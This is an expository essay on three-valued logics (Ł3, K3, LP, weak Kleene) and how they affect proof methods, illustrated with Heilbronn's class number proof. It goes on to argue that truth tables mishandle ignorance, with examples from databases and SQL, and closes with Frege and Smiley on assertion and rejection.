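Classically, p → ¬p and ¬p → p can't both be true, so ¬(p → ¬p) ∨ ¬(¬p → p) is always true. In Ł3, it can be false. If p is ½, then ¬p is also ½, and Łukasiewicz gives ½ → ½ the value 1. Both conditionals are therefore 1, which makes their negations, and the whole disjunction, 0.

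### Laws that survive

The rules for "not" and "if" from the last section are enough to check the laws that Ł3 keeps:

- **Identity.** "If p then p" is a theorem, because there is no drop from p to p.
- **Double negation.** ¬¬p has the value 1 − (1 − v(p)), which is v(p).
- **De Morgan's laws.** "Not (p and q)" always has the same value as "not p or not q", because 1 minus the smaller of two values is the larger of the values that result from subtracting each from 1. "Not (p or q)" matches "not p and not q" for the same sort of reason.
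- **Modus ponens.** From p and p → q one may infer q. If p is 1, then p → q has the same value as q, so if the conditional is 1 too, q is 1.

Wajsberg's axioms add contraposition (from ¬p → ¬q to q → p) and the chaining of conditionals. The law that a false claim implies anything, ¬p → (p → q), also remains valid.

Every theorem of Ł3 is also a theorem of classical logic. When every sentence letter is 1 or 0, Ł3's tables match the classical ones, so a sentence that is 1 in all 3-valued cases is also 1 in all classical cases. For the same reason, every argument that is valid in Ł3 is also classically valid.

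Modus ponens also has a limit. It is safe when its premises are fully true, but it guarantees nothing about the conclusion when they are half true. For example, if p and p → q are both ½, q may be 0.

### Proving a conditional by assuming its first half

To prove "if A then B", mathematicians usually assume A and derive B. The deduction theorem of classical logic justifies this: A entails B exactly when A → B is a theorem, and the same holds with additional premises. This equivalence fails in Ł3.

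For example, the contradiction p ∧ ¬p is never 1, so there is no case in which it is 1 and q is not. It therefore entails every sentence q, as in classical logic. But (p ∧ ¬p) → q is not a theorem, because its value is ½ → 0 = ½ when p is ½ and q is 0.

From p ∧ ¬p we can derive both ¬p and p, and two steps of modus ponens with the law ¬p → (p → q) then give q. This derivation uses the premise twice. A premise with the value ½ falls short of full truth by ½, so two uses can add up to a loss of 1, which is enough to bring the conclusion down to 0. The conditional (p ∧ ¬p) → q allows for only one use of the premise.

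So the repair is to state the premise twice. In Ł3, A entails B exactly when A → (A → B) is a theorem. The proof takes three lines:

1. If A is 1, then A → (A → B) has the same value as B.
2. If A is ½, then A → B is at least ½, so there is no drop from A to A → B, and the whole is 1.
3. If A is 0, the whole is 1.

The double conditional is therefore 1 in every case exactly when A entails B, meaning that B is 1 in every case where A is 1. Two mentions of A are always enough in Ł3, even if the derivation used A ten times.

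According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a repair of this kind works for Łukasiewicz's systems with any finite number of values. In the system with infinitely many values, some number of repetitions is enough for each valid argument, but no single number is enough for all of them. K3 doesn't have even this weaker deduction theorem.

A related mistake is to apply contraposition to entailment. One may infer ¬q → ¬p from the conditional p → q, but "p entails q" doesn't guarantee that ¬q entails ¬p. For example, a contradiction p ∧ ¬p entails q, but ¬q doesn't entail ¬(p ∧ ¬p). If it did, the law of non-contradiction would follow from any true negation.

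### Proof by contradiction

In a reductio ad absurdum, one derives a contradiction from A and concludes ¬A. In Ł3 the derivation shows only that A is never 1. A may still be ½, and then ¬A is ½ too. For instance, p ∧ ¬p entails itself, which is a contradiction, but ¬(p ∧ ¬p) is not a theorem.

The repaired deduction theorem implies that if A entails a sentence that is always false, written 0, then A → (A → 0) is a theorem. Łukasiewicz defined ¬A as A → 0, so this theorem is A → ¬A. We can't go on to infer ¬A, as classical logicians would, because that step is one of the disguised forms of excluded middle. By Tarski's definition of "possibly", A → ¬A means "possibly not A". So if someone derived an absurdity from "He will be in Warsaw at noon", a follower of Łukasiewicz could conclude that he may not be there, but not that he won't be.

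A reductio still works if it uses the assumption A only once and ends in a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, because it then establishes A → 0, which is ¬A. But mathematicians don't normally count how often they use an assumption, and in classical logic they don't need to.

### Arguing from both cases

Another common method is to prove q by showing that it follows from p and that it also follows from not p. This relies on two principles. The first is that if p entails q and r entails q, then "p or r" entails q. This holds in Ł3, because "p or r" has the value 1 only if p or r does. The second is that we can always assume "p or not p", which does not hold in Ł3.

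The conclusion of such an argument can even be false. Let q be ¬(p ↔ ¬p), meaning that p is not equivalent to its negation. If p is 1 or 0, then q is 1, so p entails q and ¬p entails q. But if p is ½, then p ↔ ¬p is 1, so q is 0.

The method gives a slightly stronger result if we have proved the conditionals p → q and ¬p → q, not just the entailments. Then q is at least as true as p and at least as true as ¬p. One of those is at least ½, so q can't be false. But q can still be ½, so we are not entitled to assert it.

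### Gauss's class number conjecture

Number theory has a famous proof of this kind. Whole numbers can be broken down into primes in only one way, but this can fail once we add the square root of a negative number. If we add √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. Each such number system has a discriminant D, a negative whole number that identifies it, and a class number h(D), which roughly measures how badly unique factorization fails. If h(D) is 1, factorization is unique.

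In his *Disquisitiones Arithmeticae* of 1801, Gauss conjectured that h(D) tends to infinity as D tends to minus infinity. This implies that only finitely many of these systems have any given class number. Goldfeld's *The Gauss Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields* credits Hans Heilbronn with the first proof, in 1934.

The proof depends on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which says about the zeros of a whole family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, what the Riemann hypothesis says about those of the zeta function. Several people contributed:

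- In 1918 Erich Hecke showed that Gauss's conjecture follows if the generalized hypothesis is true.
- In 1933 Max Deuring showed that if infinitely many of the systems had class number 1, the ordinary Riemann hypothesis would be true. So if the ordinary hypothesis is false, only finitely many have class number 1.
- In 1934 Louis Mordell extended this to all class numbers, so that Gauss's conjecture follows if the ordinary hypothesis is false.
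- Later in 1934 Heilbronn showed that it follows if the generalized hypothesis is false.

Hecke's and Mordell's results together don't prove Gauss's conjecture, because the ordinary hypothesis might have been true and the generalized one false. Heilbronn's result covers that possibility. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, the conjecture then holds by the "law of the excluded middle". Siegel, in *On the Class Number of Quadratic Number Fields*, called the proof an "ingenious combination of the two approaches by Hecke and Deuring". For almost a century, mathematicians knew that the conjecture was true without knowing which half of the argument applied.

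If the generalized Riemann hypothesis had the value ½, neither half of Heilbronn's proof would apply, so a mathematician who assigned ½ to every open question would have had to reject the proof in 1934. Łukasiewicz's own reading of ½ doesn't require this. He used the value for matters that nothing yet decides, and it's hard to see how the position of a zero could be one.

Even in classical logic, arguing from both cases had a drawback. MacTutor calls the proof ineffective, meaning that we can't use it to work out how far to search to be sure of finding every system with a given class number. If the generalized hypothesis is false, that limit depends on the location of a zero that violates it, and nobody had found one.

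For example, Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved in 1934 that at most one system had unique factorization beyond the nine Gauss had observed (Tao, 2026, *An experimental AI-math challenge*). Their argument gave no upper limit on the size of a tenth system's discriminant, so a search could not rule it out. Kurt Heegner ruled it out in 1952 by a different method. According to MacTutor, the first effective version of Heilbronn's theorem for all class numbers came only in 1983, when Benedict Gross and Don Zagier completed a conditional result of Goldfeld's.

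In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a proof of both the ordinary Riemann hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Gauss's conjecture therefore follows from Hecke's result alone, without an argument from both cases. This route should also give a computable bound, because it doesn't depend on the position of an unknown zero.

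At least as they stand, the new proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis still use excluded middle, though elsewhere in the argument, so they don't give a mathematician who rejects it a way to accept Gauss's conjecture. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the axioms on which the Lean proof depends, including Lean's axiom of choice, which Lean's library uses to derive excluded middle for every proposition. The much shorter proof that Luke Sernau and colleagues posted on 25 November depends on the same axioms.

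### K3, LP and weak Kleene

Other three-valued logics lose different theorems or proof methods. Kleene thought of truth values as the results of computations, some of which never finish. If a computer evaluates "p and q" by working out p and then q, it gets no answer when either computation runs forever. The tables for this procedure define weak Kleene logic, in which a compound sentence is ½ whenever any part of it is. If the computer runs both computations in parallel, it can stop as soon as one returns "false", because the conjunction is then false regardless of the other result. This gives the tables of K3. Both logics define "if p then q" as "not p or q" and designate only 1.

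Like K3, and for the same reason, weak Kleene logic has no tautologies unless the language includes a constant that always has the value 1. Both logics still have valid arguments, including modus ponens, so one can use them to derive conclusions from premises, but not to prove anything without premises.

Some classically valid arguments also fail in weak Kleene logic. Dmitri Bochvar, who proposed a logic with these tables in 1938, took ½ to mean "meaningless". On that reading, "Snow is white" doesn't entail "Snow is white or q", because q might be meaningless, which would make the whole disjunction meaningless.

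The Logic of Paradox (LP) has the same truth tables as K3 but designates both 1 and ½. Florencio Asenjo introduced it in 1966, and Graham Priest later championed it for sentences like the liar. Priest thinks such a sentence is both true and false. If so, it is at least true, so it makes sense to count ½ as good enough to assert.

LP has all the classical tautologies. The Open Logic Project proves this by showing that any sentence that is 0 in some three-valued case is also 0 in some classical case, and so is not a classical tautology. The classical case comes from changing every letter that is ½ to 1. In K3's tables, if a compound sentence is 1 or 0 while some of its letters are ½, it keeps that value when those letters become 1. The sentence is therefore still 0, and all its letters are now classical. This argument would fail in Ł3, where p → ¬p is 1 when p is ½, because ½ → ½ is 1, but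 0 when p is 1.

LP keeps the classical theorems but loses some classically valid arguments. One is disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "p or q" and "not p" to q. If p is ½ and q is 0, both premises are ½ and therefore designated, but the conclusion is not. Since "if p then q" means "not p or q" here, modus ponens fails in the same way. A contradiction also no longer entails everything.

That last loss can be an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example by the logician Nuel Belnap, in which a computer collects information from several users. One user enters that p is true and q is false, and another enters that p is false. In classical logic the computer would have to conclude that q is true, even though p and q are unrelated. To keep the conflict about p from affecting q, Belnap used a four-valued logic with separate values for "neither" and "both". LP also blocks the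 inference from the conflict about p to q.

The table compares the four logics, leaving constants aside.

| | Ł3 | K3 | LP | Weak Kleene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated values | 1 | 1 | 1 and ½ | 1 |
| "p or not p" is a theorem | no | no | yes | no |
| "If p then p" is a theorem | yes | no | yes | no |
| "p and not p" entails q | yes | yes | no | yes |
| p and "if p then q" entail q | yes | yes | no | yes |
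| "p or q" and "not p" entail q | yes | yes | no | yes |
| p entails "p or q" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| If p entails q and "not p" entails q, then q is a theorem | no | no | yes | no |

Heilbronn's argument from both cases would be valid in LP, which has excluded middle. But many ordinary proofs would fail because they use modus ponens, which is invalid in LP.

### Getting classical logic back

Someone who adopts Ł3 for predictions need not give up classical mathematics. In Ł3, "p or not p" has the value 1 only if p is 1 or 0. Adding excluded middle as a law for all sentences therefore rules out every case in which some sentence is ½, leaving only the classical cases. Adding contraction or Peirce's law instead would have the same effect, since each has excluded middle as a special case.

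We can restore classical reasoning for one subject at a time. Any classically valid argument becomes valid in Ł3 if we add "p or not p" as a premise for each sentence letter p that occurs in it. A follower of Łukasiewicz who thinks that every statement about whole numbers is true or false can therefore use reductio and argue by cases from p and not p in number theory, but refuse to do so about whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow. The same premises are enough for K3 and weak Kleene logic. In LP these premises are already theorems, so they add nothing, and we have to assume instead that no sentence in the argument is both true and false.

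Without any such assumption, Ł3 still has a weaker version of excluded middle as a theorem:

p ∨ ¬p ∨ (p ↔ ¬p)

The disjunction p ∨ ¬p ∨ (p ↔ ¬p) is always 1, because at least one of its parts is always 1. If p is 1, the first part is 1. If p is 0, ¬p is 1. If p is ½, ¬p is also ½, and two sentences with the same value are equivalent, so p ↔ ¬p is 1.

The law holds only if there are at most three values. If p could be ¼, for example, ¬p would be ¾. The conditional from p to ¬p would be 1 and the conditional from ¬p to p would be 1 − ¾ + ¼ = ½, so p ↔ ¬p would be ½. The largest of the three parts would then be ¾, which is less than 1.

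This theorem also makes a kind of proof by cases available in Ł3. If q follows from p, from ¬p and from p ↔ ¬p, then q is a theorem. Classical mathematicians can skip the third case because p ↔ ¬p is a contradiction in classical logic and entails everything. In Ł3 it doesn't entail everything, so the third case needs its own proof. To prove Gauss's conjecture this way without assuming that the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true or false, Heilbronn would also have had to derive the conjecture from the supposition that the hypothesis is equivalent to its own negation.

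## Why ignorance does not follow truth tables

Łukasiewicz meant ½ for matters that nothing yet decides. When a language model can't answer a question, the question usually has an answer that the model lacks. One could keep the three-valued tables but change what the values mean, so that a claim gets 1 if the speaker knows it is true, 0 if the speaker knows it is false, and ½ otherwise. The speaker would then assert the claims with the value 1, deny those with the value 0 and abstain on the rest.

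Kleene suggested reading ½ as "unknown". Ciucci and Dubois (2012), in *Three-valued logics for incomplete information and epistemic logic*, call this the most common reading outside fuzzy logic, which deals with degrees of truth. They trace its appeal to ordinary speech, where people often say "It is true" to mean "I know that it is true".

The tables give sensible results for many sentences. If the speaker knows that p is false, "p and q" gets 0 whatever the value of q, which is right because the speaker also knows that "p and q" is false. But the tables can give wrong results when a sentence contains the same unknown claim twice.

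### George's marital status

Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry (2014), in *Borderline vs. unknown*, give the example of a small database about John, Paul, George and Ringo that doesn't record whether George is single. Let p be "George is single". Someone who consults the database doesn't know p and doesn't know "not p" either, so both get ½. Now compare two sentences:

- "George is single or George is single" says no more than p does, so the speaker doesn't know it.
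- "George is single or George is not single" is something the speaker knows without any information about George.

Suppose a speaker doesn't know whether George is single, so "George is single" and "George is not single" both have the value ½. A truth table must then give "George is single or George is single" and "George is single or George is not single" the same value, because each joins two sentences valued ½ with "or". If that value is ½, the speaker has to abstain on the second sentence, even though it must be true. If it is 1, the speaker may assert the first, which amounts to asserting that George is single. The table for "and" has the same problem, because when p is unknown, "p and p" is also unknown, but "p and not p" is known to be false.

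Adding more truth values doesn't help. Suppose a system has ten, and take eleven unrelated claims that the speaker can't judge true or false. At least two of them, say p and q, must have the same value, and so must their negations. The tables then give "p or not p" and "p or not q" the same value, but the speaker knows only that the first is true. Łukasiewicz's four-valued system has only two values between true and false, so it must treat at least two of any three unknown claims as equivalent.

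In *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade hold that degrees of truth usually follow truth tables but degrees of belief can't. Any account of belief that assumes such tables, they argue, either collapses into ordinary two-valued truth or can express very little. George's case shows how the collapse happens with three values. If the speaker must know every classical logical truth and also follow the tables, no claim can have the value ½, so the speaker has to know everything.

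Kubyshkina (2016), in *Representing ignorance*, instead proposes a truth-functional treatment, arguing that ignorance need not be defined in terms of knowledge. But if such a treatment has finitely many values, the argument about unrelated questions applies to it too, unless its speakers can fail to know something as simple as "p or not p".

### Two errors in Ł3

A speaker who used Ł3 to decide what to assert would abstain on some things they know and assert some things they don't. For example, if the speaker doesn't know whether George is single, Ł3 gives "George is single or George is not single" the value ½, so the speaker would abstain even though they know the sentence is true.

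It also tells the speaker to assert things that the speaker does not know. Łukasiewicz's conditional is true whenever both of its parts are ½, even if they have nothing to do with each other. Nobody knows whether a mosquito annoyed Caesar at the Rubicon, so for someone consulting the database the following sentences both have the value 1:

- "If George is single, a mosquito annoyed Caesar at the Rubicon."
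- "If George is single, no mosquito annoyed Caesar at the Rubicon."

A listener who trusts the speaker and knows that George is single could infer both that a mosquito annoyed Caesar and that none did. If the speaker learns that George is single, both conditionals drop from 1 to ½, so the speaker supposedly stops knowing two facts by learning another.

Even on the undemanding classical reading, "if p then q" rules out the case where p is true and q is false, and a speaker who knows nothing about p or q can't rule that out. Łukasiewicz's table correctly makes "if p then p" true when p is unknown. But a truth table uses only the values of the parts, so it must then also make "if p then q" true when both p and q are unknown.

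The classical tautology ¬(p → ¬p) ∨ ¬(¬p → p) gives a third kind of error, because it has the value 0 in Ł3 when p has the third value. Let p be "George is single". If the third value means "unknown", a speaker who doesn't know whether George is single would have to know that the whole formula is false.

### Why K3 is safe

In K3, "if p then q" means "not p or q", so it is ½ when p and q are both unknown, which removes the false claims to knowledge.

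To prove it, call any way of replacing every ½ among the sentence letters with 1 or 0 a filling-in. Letters that already have the value 1 or 0 keep it. The claim is that a sentence with the value 1 in K3 is true on every filling-in, and that a sentence with the value 0 is false on every filling-in. The proof is by induction on the way the sentence is built up:

1. A single letter with the value 1 or 0 keeps it, by definition.
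2. If "not B" is 1, then B is 0. We may assume that the claim holds for the shorter sentence B, so B is false on every filling-in and "not B" is true on every one. The case in which "not B" is 0 is the same with the values exchanged.
3. If "B and C" is 1, then B and C are both 1, so both are true on every filling-in, and so is "B and C". If "B and C" is 0, at least one of B and C is 0. That part is false on every filling-in, which makes the whole false.
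4. If "B or C" is 1, at least one part is 1 and stays true. If it is 0, both parts are 0 and stay false.

If every claim is either true or false, and the speaker is right about the claims marked 1 and 0, then some way of replacing each ½ with 1 or 0 matches the facts. A sentence that K3 gives the value 1 keeps that value under every such replacement, so a speaker who asserts only those sentences will never assert a falsehood. The proof fails for Łukasiewicz's conditional, because ½ → ½ has the value 1 but one replacement turns it into 1 → 0, which has the value 0.

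Fitting (1991), in *Kleene’s Logic, Generalized*, describes the same property with two orderings of the values. ½ lies between 0 and 1 in the truth ordering but below both in the knowledge ordering, since a speaker who learns more may move from ½ to either. "And" and "or" preserve the knowledge ordering, so new information can turn a ½ into a 1 or a 0 but can't change an existing 1 or 0.

The converse of the safety result is false. "George is single or George is not single" is true on both filling-ins but has the value ½ in K3. Ciucci and colleagues give a less obvious pair of sentences, a ∨ b and a ∨ (¬a ∧ b), which are equivalent in classical logic. If a is unknown and b is known to be true, the first has the value 1 and the second has max(½, min(½, 1)) = ½. So whether a speaker who follows K3 should assert something can depend on how it is worded.

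This loss happens only when a letter occurs more than once. If B and C have no letters in common, any truth value that B can take may occur together with any that C can take, so the tables for "and" and "or" give exactly the right answer. In "p or not p", the two halves can't vary independently, and the tables don't account for that.

### Two suspects

Suppose a detective knows that the butler or the gardener, or possibly both, committed a murder, but doesn't know which. Let A be "The butler did it" and B be "The gardener did it". The detective can't assert or deny either one, so both are ½. That makes "A or B" ½ too, even though the detective knows that it's true. "A or B" is 1 only if at least one of A and B is 1, and then the detective would have to know that the butler did it or know that the gardener did. This happens in both Ł3 and K3, which have the same table for "or".

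Ł3 does not avoid this problem. It assigns the value 1 to "If the butler didn't do it, the gardener did", but it also assigns 1 to "If the butler didn't do it, the cook did" when the detective knows nothing about the cook.

This problem differs from George's because no letter repeats in "A or B". Checking every filling-in doesn't solve it, because one filling-in makes both suspects innocent. The detective has ruled that case out, but the values of A and B don't show this.

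We can count how much the three values leave out. With two suspects there are four cases: both guilty, only the butler, only the gardener, and neither. What the detective knows amounts to a set of cases that are still possible, and four cases form 15 non-empty sets. Giving each of A and B one of three values yields only 3 × 3 = 9 of them. The six missing states of knowledge are those in which all the detective knows is one of the following:

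- At least one of them did it.
- At most one of them did it.
- Exactly one of them did it.
- They are both guilty or both innocent.
- If the butler did it, so did the gardener.
- If the gardener did it, so did the butler.

With three suspects, three-valued descriptions can express 27 of the 255 possible states of knowledge. Ciucci and colleagues point out that these descriptions treat a speaker's knowledge of each claim as independent of their knowledge of the others, and they compare this to assuming that random variables are statistically independent. If a detective knows that exactly one of A and B did it, marking both ½ loses that useful information.

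### Supervaluations

One repair is to store the possible cases themselves. Bas van Fraassen introduced supervaluations for sentences with names that refer to nothing, and Kit Fine later applied them to vague words. A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every admissible way of filling in the missing truth values, superfalse if it is false on all of them, and unsettled otherwise. For the detective, the admissible ways are the three in which at least one suspect is guilty, so "A or B" is supertrue even though A and B are both unsettled.

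The next table compares the methods for p, "George is single", and q, "A mosquito annoyed Caesar at the Rubicon". Both are unknown, and every combination of true and false for them is admissible. In the last column, 1 means supertrue, 0 means superfalse and ½ means unsettled, and "if A, then B" means "not A, or B".

| Sentence | Ł3 | K3 | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| p or p | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| p or not p | ½ | ½ | 1 |
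| p and not p | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| if p then p | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| if p then q | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Supervaluations keep every classical tautology, but they are not truth-functional, because the statuses of p and q do not always determine the status of "p or q". When they don't, one has to go back to the possible ways of assigning true or false to the unknown letters. With 20 unknown letters there can be 1,048,576 of these assignments, although cleverer methods can often avoid checking each one.

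Another drawback of supervaluations is that they restrict argument by cases in proofs that contain the words "it is supertrue that". If p is supertrue, then so is "It is supertrue that p", and the same goes for "not p". Arguing by cases from "p or not p", one would conclude that either p or "not p" is supertrue. That conclusion is wrong whenever p is unsettled, even though excluded middle, "p or not p", is still supertrue.

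The method also gives the same results whether the unsettled claims lack a truth value or are merely unknown. Ciucci and colleagues explain the difference with a lottery. Everyone who bought a ticket really belongs to the set of ticket buyers, but only one of the people who may have the winning ticket will turn out to be the winner. For a supervaluationist about "tall", the admissible filling-ins are like the ticket buyers, because they all have equal standing and none is uniquely correct. For the detective, they are like the possible winners, because one of them is what happened.

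### Knowledge as an operator

Epistemic logic, for which Jaakko Hintikka provided a possible-worlds semantics in 1962, keeps truth two-valued and adds an operator for knowledge. Ciucci and Dubois use a very simple version called MEL. In it, □p means that the speaker knows p, and a claim can have three statuses:

- **Known:** □p
- **Known to be false:** □¬p
- **Neither known:** ¬□p ∧ ¬□¬p

As with supervaluations, a non-empty set of cases represents what the speaker knows. The sentence □p means that the speaker knows that p, and it is true if p is true in every case in the set. The sentence □(p ∨ ¬p) is therefore always true. But □p ∨ □¬p, which means that the speaker knows whether p, is false in George's case. Someone who gives "p or not p" the value ½ because p is unknown has confused these last two sentences.

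Ciucci and Dubois compare treating "unknown" as a third truth value to confusing an object with a set that contains it. They represent "true" and "false" as 1 and 0, but "known to be true", "known to be false" and "unknown" as the sets {1}, {0} and {0, 1}, which list the truth values a claim may still have.

They also show how to translate three-valued logics into MEL. A sentence of K3 has the value 1 in the following circumstances:

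- p has the value 1 if □p.
- "Not p" has the value 1 if □¬p.
- "A and B" has the value 1 if A does and B does.
- "A or B" has the value 1 if A does or B does.
- "If p then q" has the value 1 if □¬p ∨ □q.

(Here p and q are single letters. For the negation of a longer sentence, one first uses De Morgan's laws to move "not" inwards until it stands in front of letters.)

Only the rule for "or" fails in the detective's case. It requires the detective to know that the butler did it or to know that the gardener did, □A ∨ □B. The detective knows only that the butler or the gardener did it, □(A ∨ B).

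Łukasiewicz's conditional can be translated in the same way. It has the value 1 when q is at least as true as p, which comes to this:

(□p → □q) ∧ (□¬q → □¬p)

In words, if the speaker knows p, the speaker knows q, and if the speaker knows that q is false, the speaker knows that p is false. Both conditionals are true when the speaker knows nothing about George or the mosquito, because the speaker then knows neither that George is single nor that no mosquito annoyed Caesar. They correctly describe the speaker's knowledge, and the error was to read them as a statement about George and the mosquito.

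The translation turns every tautology of Ł3 into a theorem of MEL, and the rules of inference carry over. But in the translated formulas, □ appears only directly in front of a letter or a negated letter, so □(A ∨ B) is not in this fragment of MEL and has no three-valued counterpart.

The same restriction explains Gonseth's objection that Ł3 counts contradictions as possible. Ciucci and Dubois note that Tarski's definition of "possibly p" agrees with "for all the speaker knows, p" only if p is a propositional letter or its negation, and a contradiction is neither.

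MEL doesn't allow one □ inside another, so it can't express that the speaker knows that she doesn't know something. It also can't combine □p with a plain p, so it can't express that what the speaker knows is true, or distinguish knowledge from mistaken belief.

Epistemic logic also overstates what speakers know. In MEL, a speaker knows everything that follows by propositional logic from what she knows. A logic for mathematics built on the same plan would have counted Fermat's Last Theorem as known in 1959 to anyone who knew the axioms of set theory, because it follows from them, although Andrew Wiles did not prove it until the 1990s. K3 attributes less knowledge to speakers, but it leaves out the wrong things. If a speaker doesn't know whether George is single, K3 treats "George is single or he isn't" as unknown too, whereas people and language models tend to miss truths that take long proofs.

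### Belnap's computer

The four values of Belnap's computer record what its users have told it about a claim: only that it is true, only that it is false, both, or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a conjunction counts as told false if either part does, and as told true only if both parts do. If users have told the computer that a is true and also that a is false, but have told it nothing about b, then "a and b" has the value "told only false".

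In *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, Dubois explains why this seems reasonable. One user says that a is true, another says that it is false, and neither mentions b. The user who denies a would also deny "a and b", while the other would neither affirm nor deny it.

Dubois then objects that negation leaves "both" and "nothing" as they are, so the same entry in the table applies to all four of these sentences:

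- a and b
- a and not b
- not a and b
- not a and not b

Each of the four sentences gets the value "told only false", and so does their disjunction. But if a and b are ordinary claims that are true or false, the four sentences cover every case, so their disjunction is a logical truth. Dubois calls giving it this value "hardly acceptable".

"Told only false" isn't a good record of what the users said, even if, as Belnap could reply, it doesn't mean false. The user who denied a ruled out the first two cases, and the user who affirmed a ruled out the last two. Neither user ruled out all four, and both would presumably have affirmed the disjunction if asked.

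*On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* attributes the difficulty to a confusion between truth values and states of information. Wansing and Belnap (2010) replied in *Generalized truth values*, and Dubois responded. Whoever is right, Belnap's tables keep a contradiction about one claim from spreading to unrelated claims, which neither K3 nor MEL can do. MEL can't represent a contradictory state of information at all, because it requires at least one possible case.

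### Borderline cases

Ciucci and colleagues think that truth tables are easier to defend if ½ means "borderline". In their example, Paul is a borderline case of "tall", and George's marital status is missing from the database. Nothing about Paul is missing, since his height is on record and "borderline" is the complete answer to whether he is tall. A speaker can therefore give "Paul is tall or Paul is not tall" the value ½ without withholding anything that classical logic guarantees, unless "tall" has a sharp but unknown boundary, as Timothy Williamson believes.

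Supervaluationists still object to the tables. If two men are borderline tall, one 1.72 metres and the other 1.78, then "The shorter man is tall and the taller man is not" seems plainly false however one uses the word "tall", but Kleene's table gives it ½. Fine called such links between borderline claims penumbral connections. They resemble what the detective knows about the two suspects, and supervaluationists handle them the same way, by excluding the filling-ins on which the shorter man is tall and the taller man isn't.

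So the truth tables are disputed for borderline claims and wrong for unknown ones, at least if the speaker can follow simple logic. This matters for abstention because most questions that a language model can't answer are more like George's marital status, which is unknown, than Paul's height, which is borderline.

### Why databases use the tables anyway

In practice, a method that sometimes withholds an answer may be good enough if it takes little computation. To find the K3 value of a sentence, a computer looks up one table entry for each connective, so the work grows in proportion to the sentence's length. If the value is true or false, it stays correct however the unknown facts turn out. When no letter repeats in the sentence and the unknown facts are independent of one another, K3 also gives true or false whenever the known facts settle the answer. Fitting has used K3 to interpret logic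 programs, whose computations may never determine whether some sentences are true or false.

The best-known application is SQL, the standard language for querying databases. SQL marks a missing entry as "null", and comparing a null with anything gives "unknown". It combines "true", "false" and "unknown" by Kleene's tables for "not", "and" and "or". A search normally returns only the rows for which the condition is true.

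If someone asks such a database for everyone who is single or not single, the list will therefore leave out George. Programmers learn to expect this and ask separately for rows with a missing entry. The omission is annoying, but K3's guarantee still holds because everyone on the list satisfies the condition.

But SQL can also return wrong answers, because it doesn't keep "unknown" through the whole calculation. Suppose a shop wants a list of customers with no orders, and one order is missing the customer's name. No order has Anna's name on it, and comparing "Anna" with the missing name gives "unknown". The search for her orders drops that row and finds nothing, so SQL treats "no order exists" as true. It lists Anna even though the nameless order may be hers.

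## Declining to assert, and asserting that a claim is neither true nor false

Truth tables handle ignorance badly because they treat it as a property of the claim. The alternative is to leave the claim's truth value unchanged and look at whether the speaker asserts the claim. "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "If the door is shut, the cat is inside" all contain the content that the door is shut, but only someone who says the first sentence asserts it. An actor who says the first sentence on stage doesn't assert it either. The German logician Gottlob Frege marked the difference in 1879 by putting a vertical stroke in front of whatever he was asserting.

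A truth value is a property of a claim's content, while abstaining is something a speaker does, so a speaker can abstain on a claim that is true or false.

### Five responses to a question

Suppose somebody asks whether p is the case. The speaker can:

1. assert p
2. assert not p
3. assert that p is neither true nor false
4. reject p without asserting not p
5. say "I don't know"

Saying that p is neither true nor false is an assertion about p, even though it can sound like staying out of the argument. The assertion is wrong if p is true or false, and it needs its own evidence. A historian who searches every archive for Caesar's mosquito without success has learned nothing about whether the claim has a truth value. To learn that, the historian would need an argument about the past, such as the anti-realist's.

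"I don't know" is also an assertion, but about the speaker. It can be wrong, for instance if a model has reliably learned a date but says it doesn't know it. Still, it usually needs much less support than the assertion that a claim is neither true nor false.

The table shows how the responses apply to tomorrow's sea battle and to the birthday of a stranger at a bus stop. "Aristotle" stands for the view that open predictions are not yet true or false, and "Ockham" for the view that they are already true or false.

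| Response | "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" | "The stranger's birthday is 3 July" |
|---|---|---|
| Assert p | Ockham: true if the battle happens. Aristotle: not true while the matter is open | True if it is 3 July |
| Assert not p | Ockham: true if no battle happens. Aristotle: not true while the matter is open | Very probably true, but a guess |
| Assert that p is neither true nor false | Ockham: false. Aristotle: true while the matter is open | False, whatever the date is |
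| Reject p only | Reasonable if whoever predicted the battle had poor grounds, and on Aristotle's view also if the matter is open | Reasonable if whoever named the date was guessing |
| "I don't know" | True for most people, but misleading on Aristotle's view, because it suggests that there is already something to know | True for almost everybody |

Someone who asserts that the sea-battle sentence is neither true nor false can be wrong in two ways. Ockham may be right that sentences about the future are already true or false, or the admirals may already have signed a truce, so that the outcome is no longer open. A speaker who can't decide between Aristotle and Ockham shouldn't assert that the sentence is neither, but can truthfully say "I don't know".

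### Frege and Smiley on saying no

Rejecting p without asserting not p is the least familiar item on the list, and Frege thought that there was no such thing. In his essay "Negation" (1918–19), he argued that to deny p is simply to assert not p. One of his examples was an argument about a murder:

- If the accused was not in Berlin at the time, he did not commit the murder.
- He was not in Berlin at the time.
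- So he did not commit the murder.

The speaker of the first line only considers what follows if the accused wasn't in Berlin, without denying that he was. So the "not" there has to be part of the content. If the second line were an act of denial applied to "He was in Berlin", it would no longer match the "if" clause, and the argument would need an extra rule of inference. Frege concluded that logic needs only one act, assertion.

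The British logician Timothy Smiley defended rejection as a separate act in "Rejection" (1996). People answer yes-or-no questions with "No", but they can't put that answer inside an "if" clause the way they can put "not" there. Frege's example shows that some negations are part of the content, but not that every "no" is.

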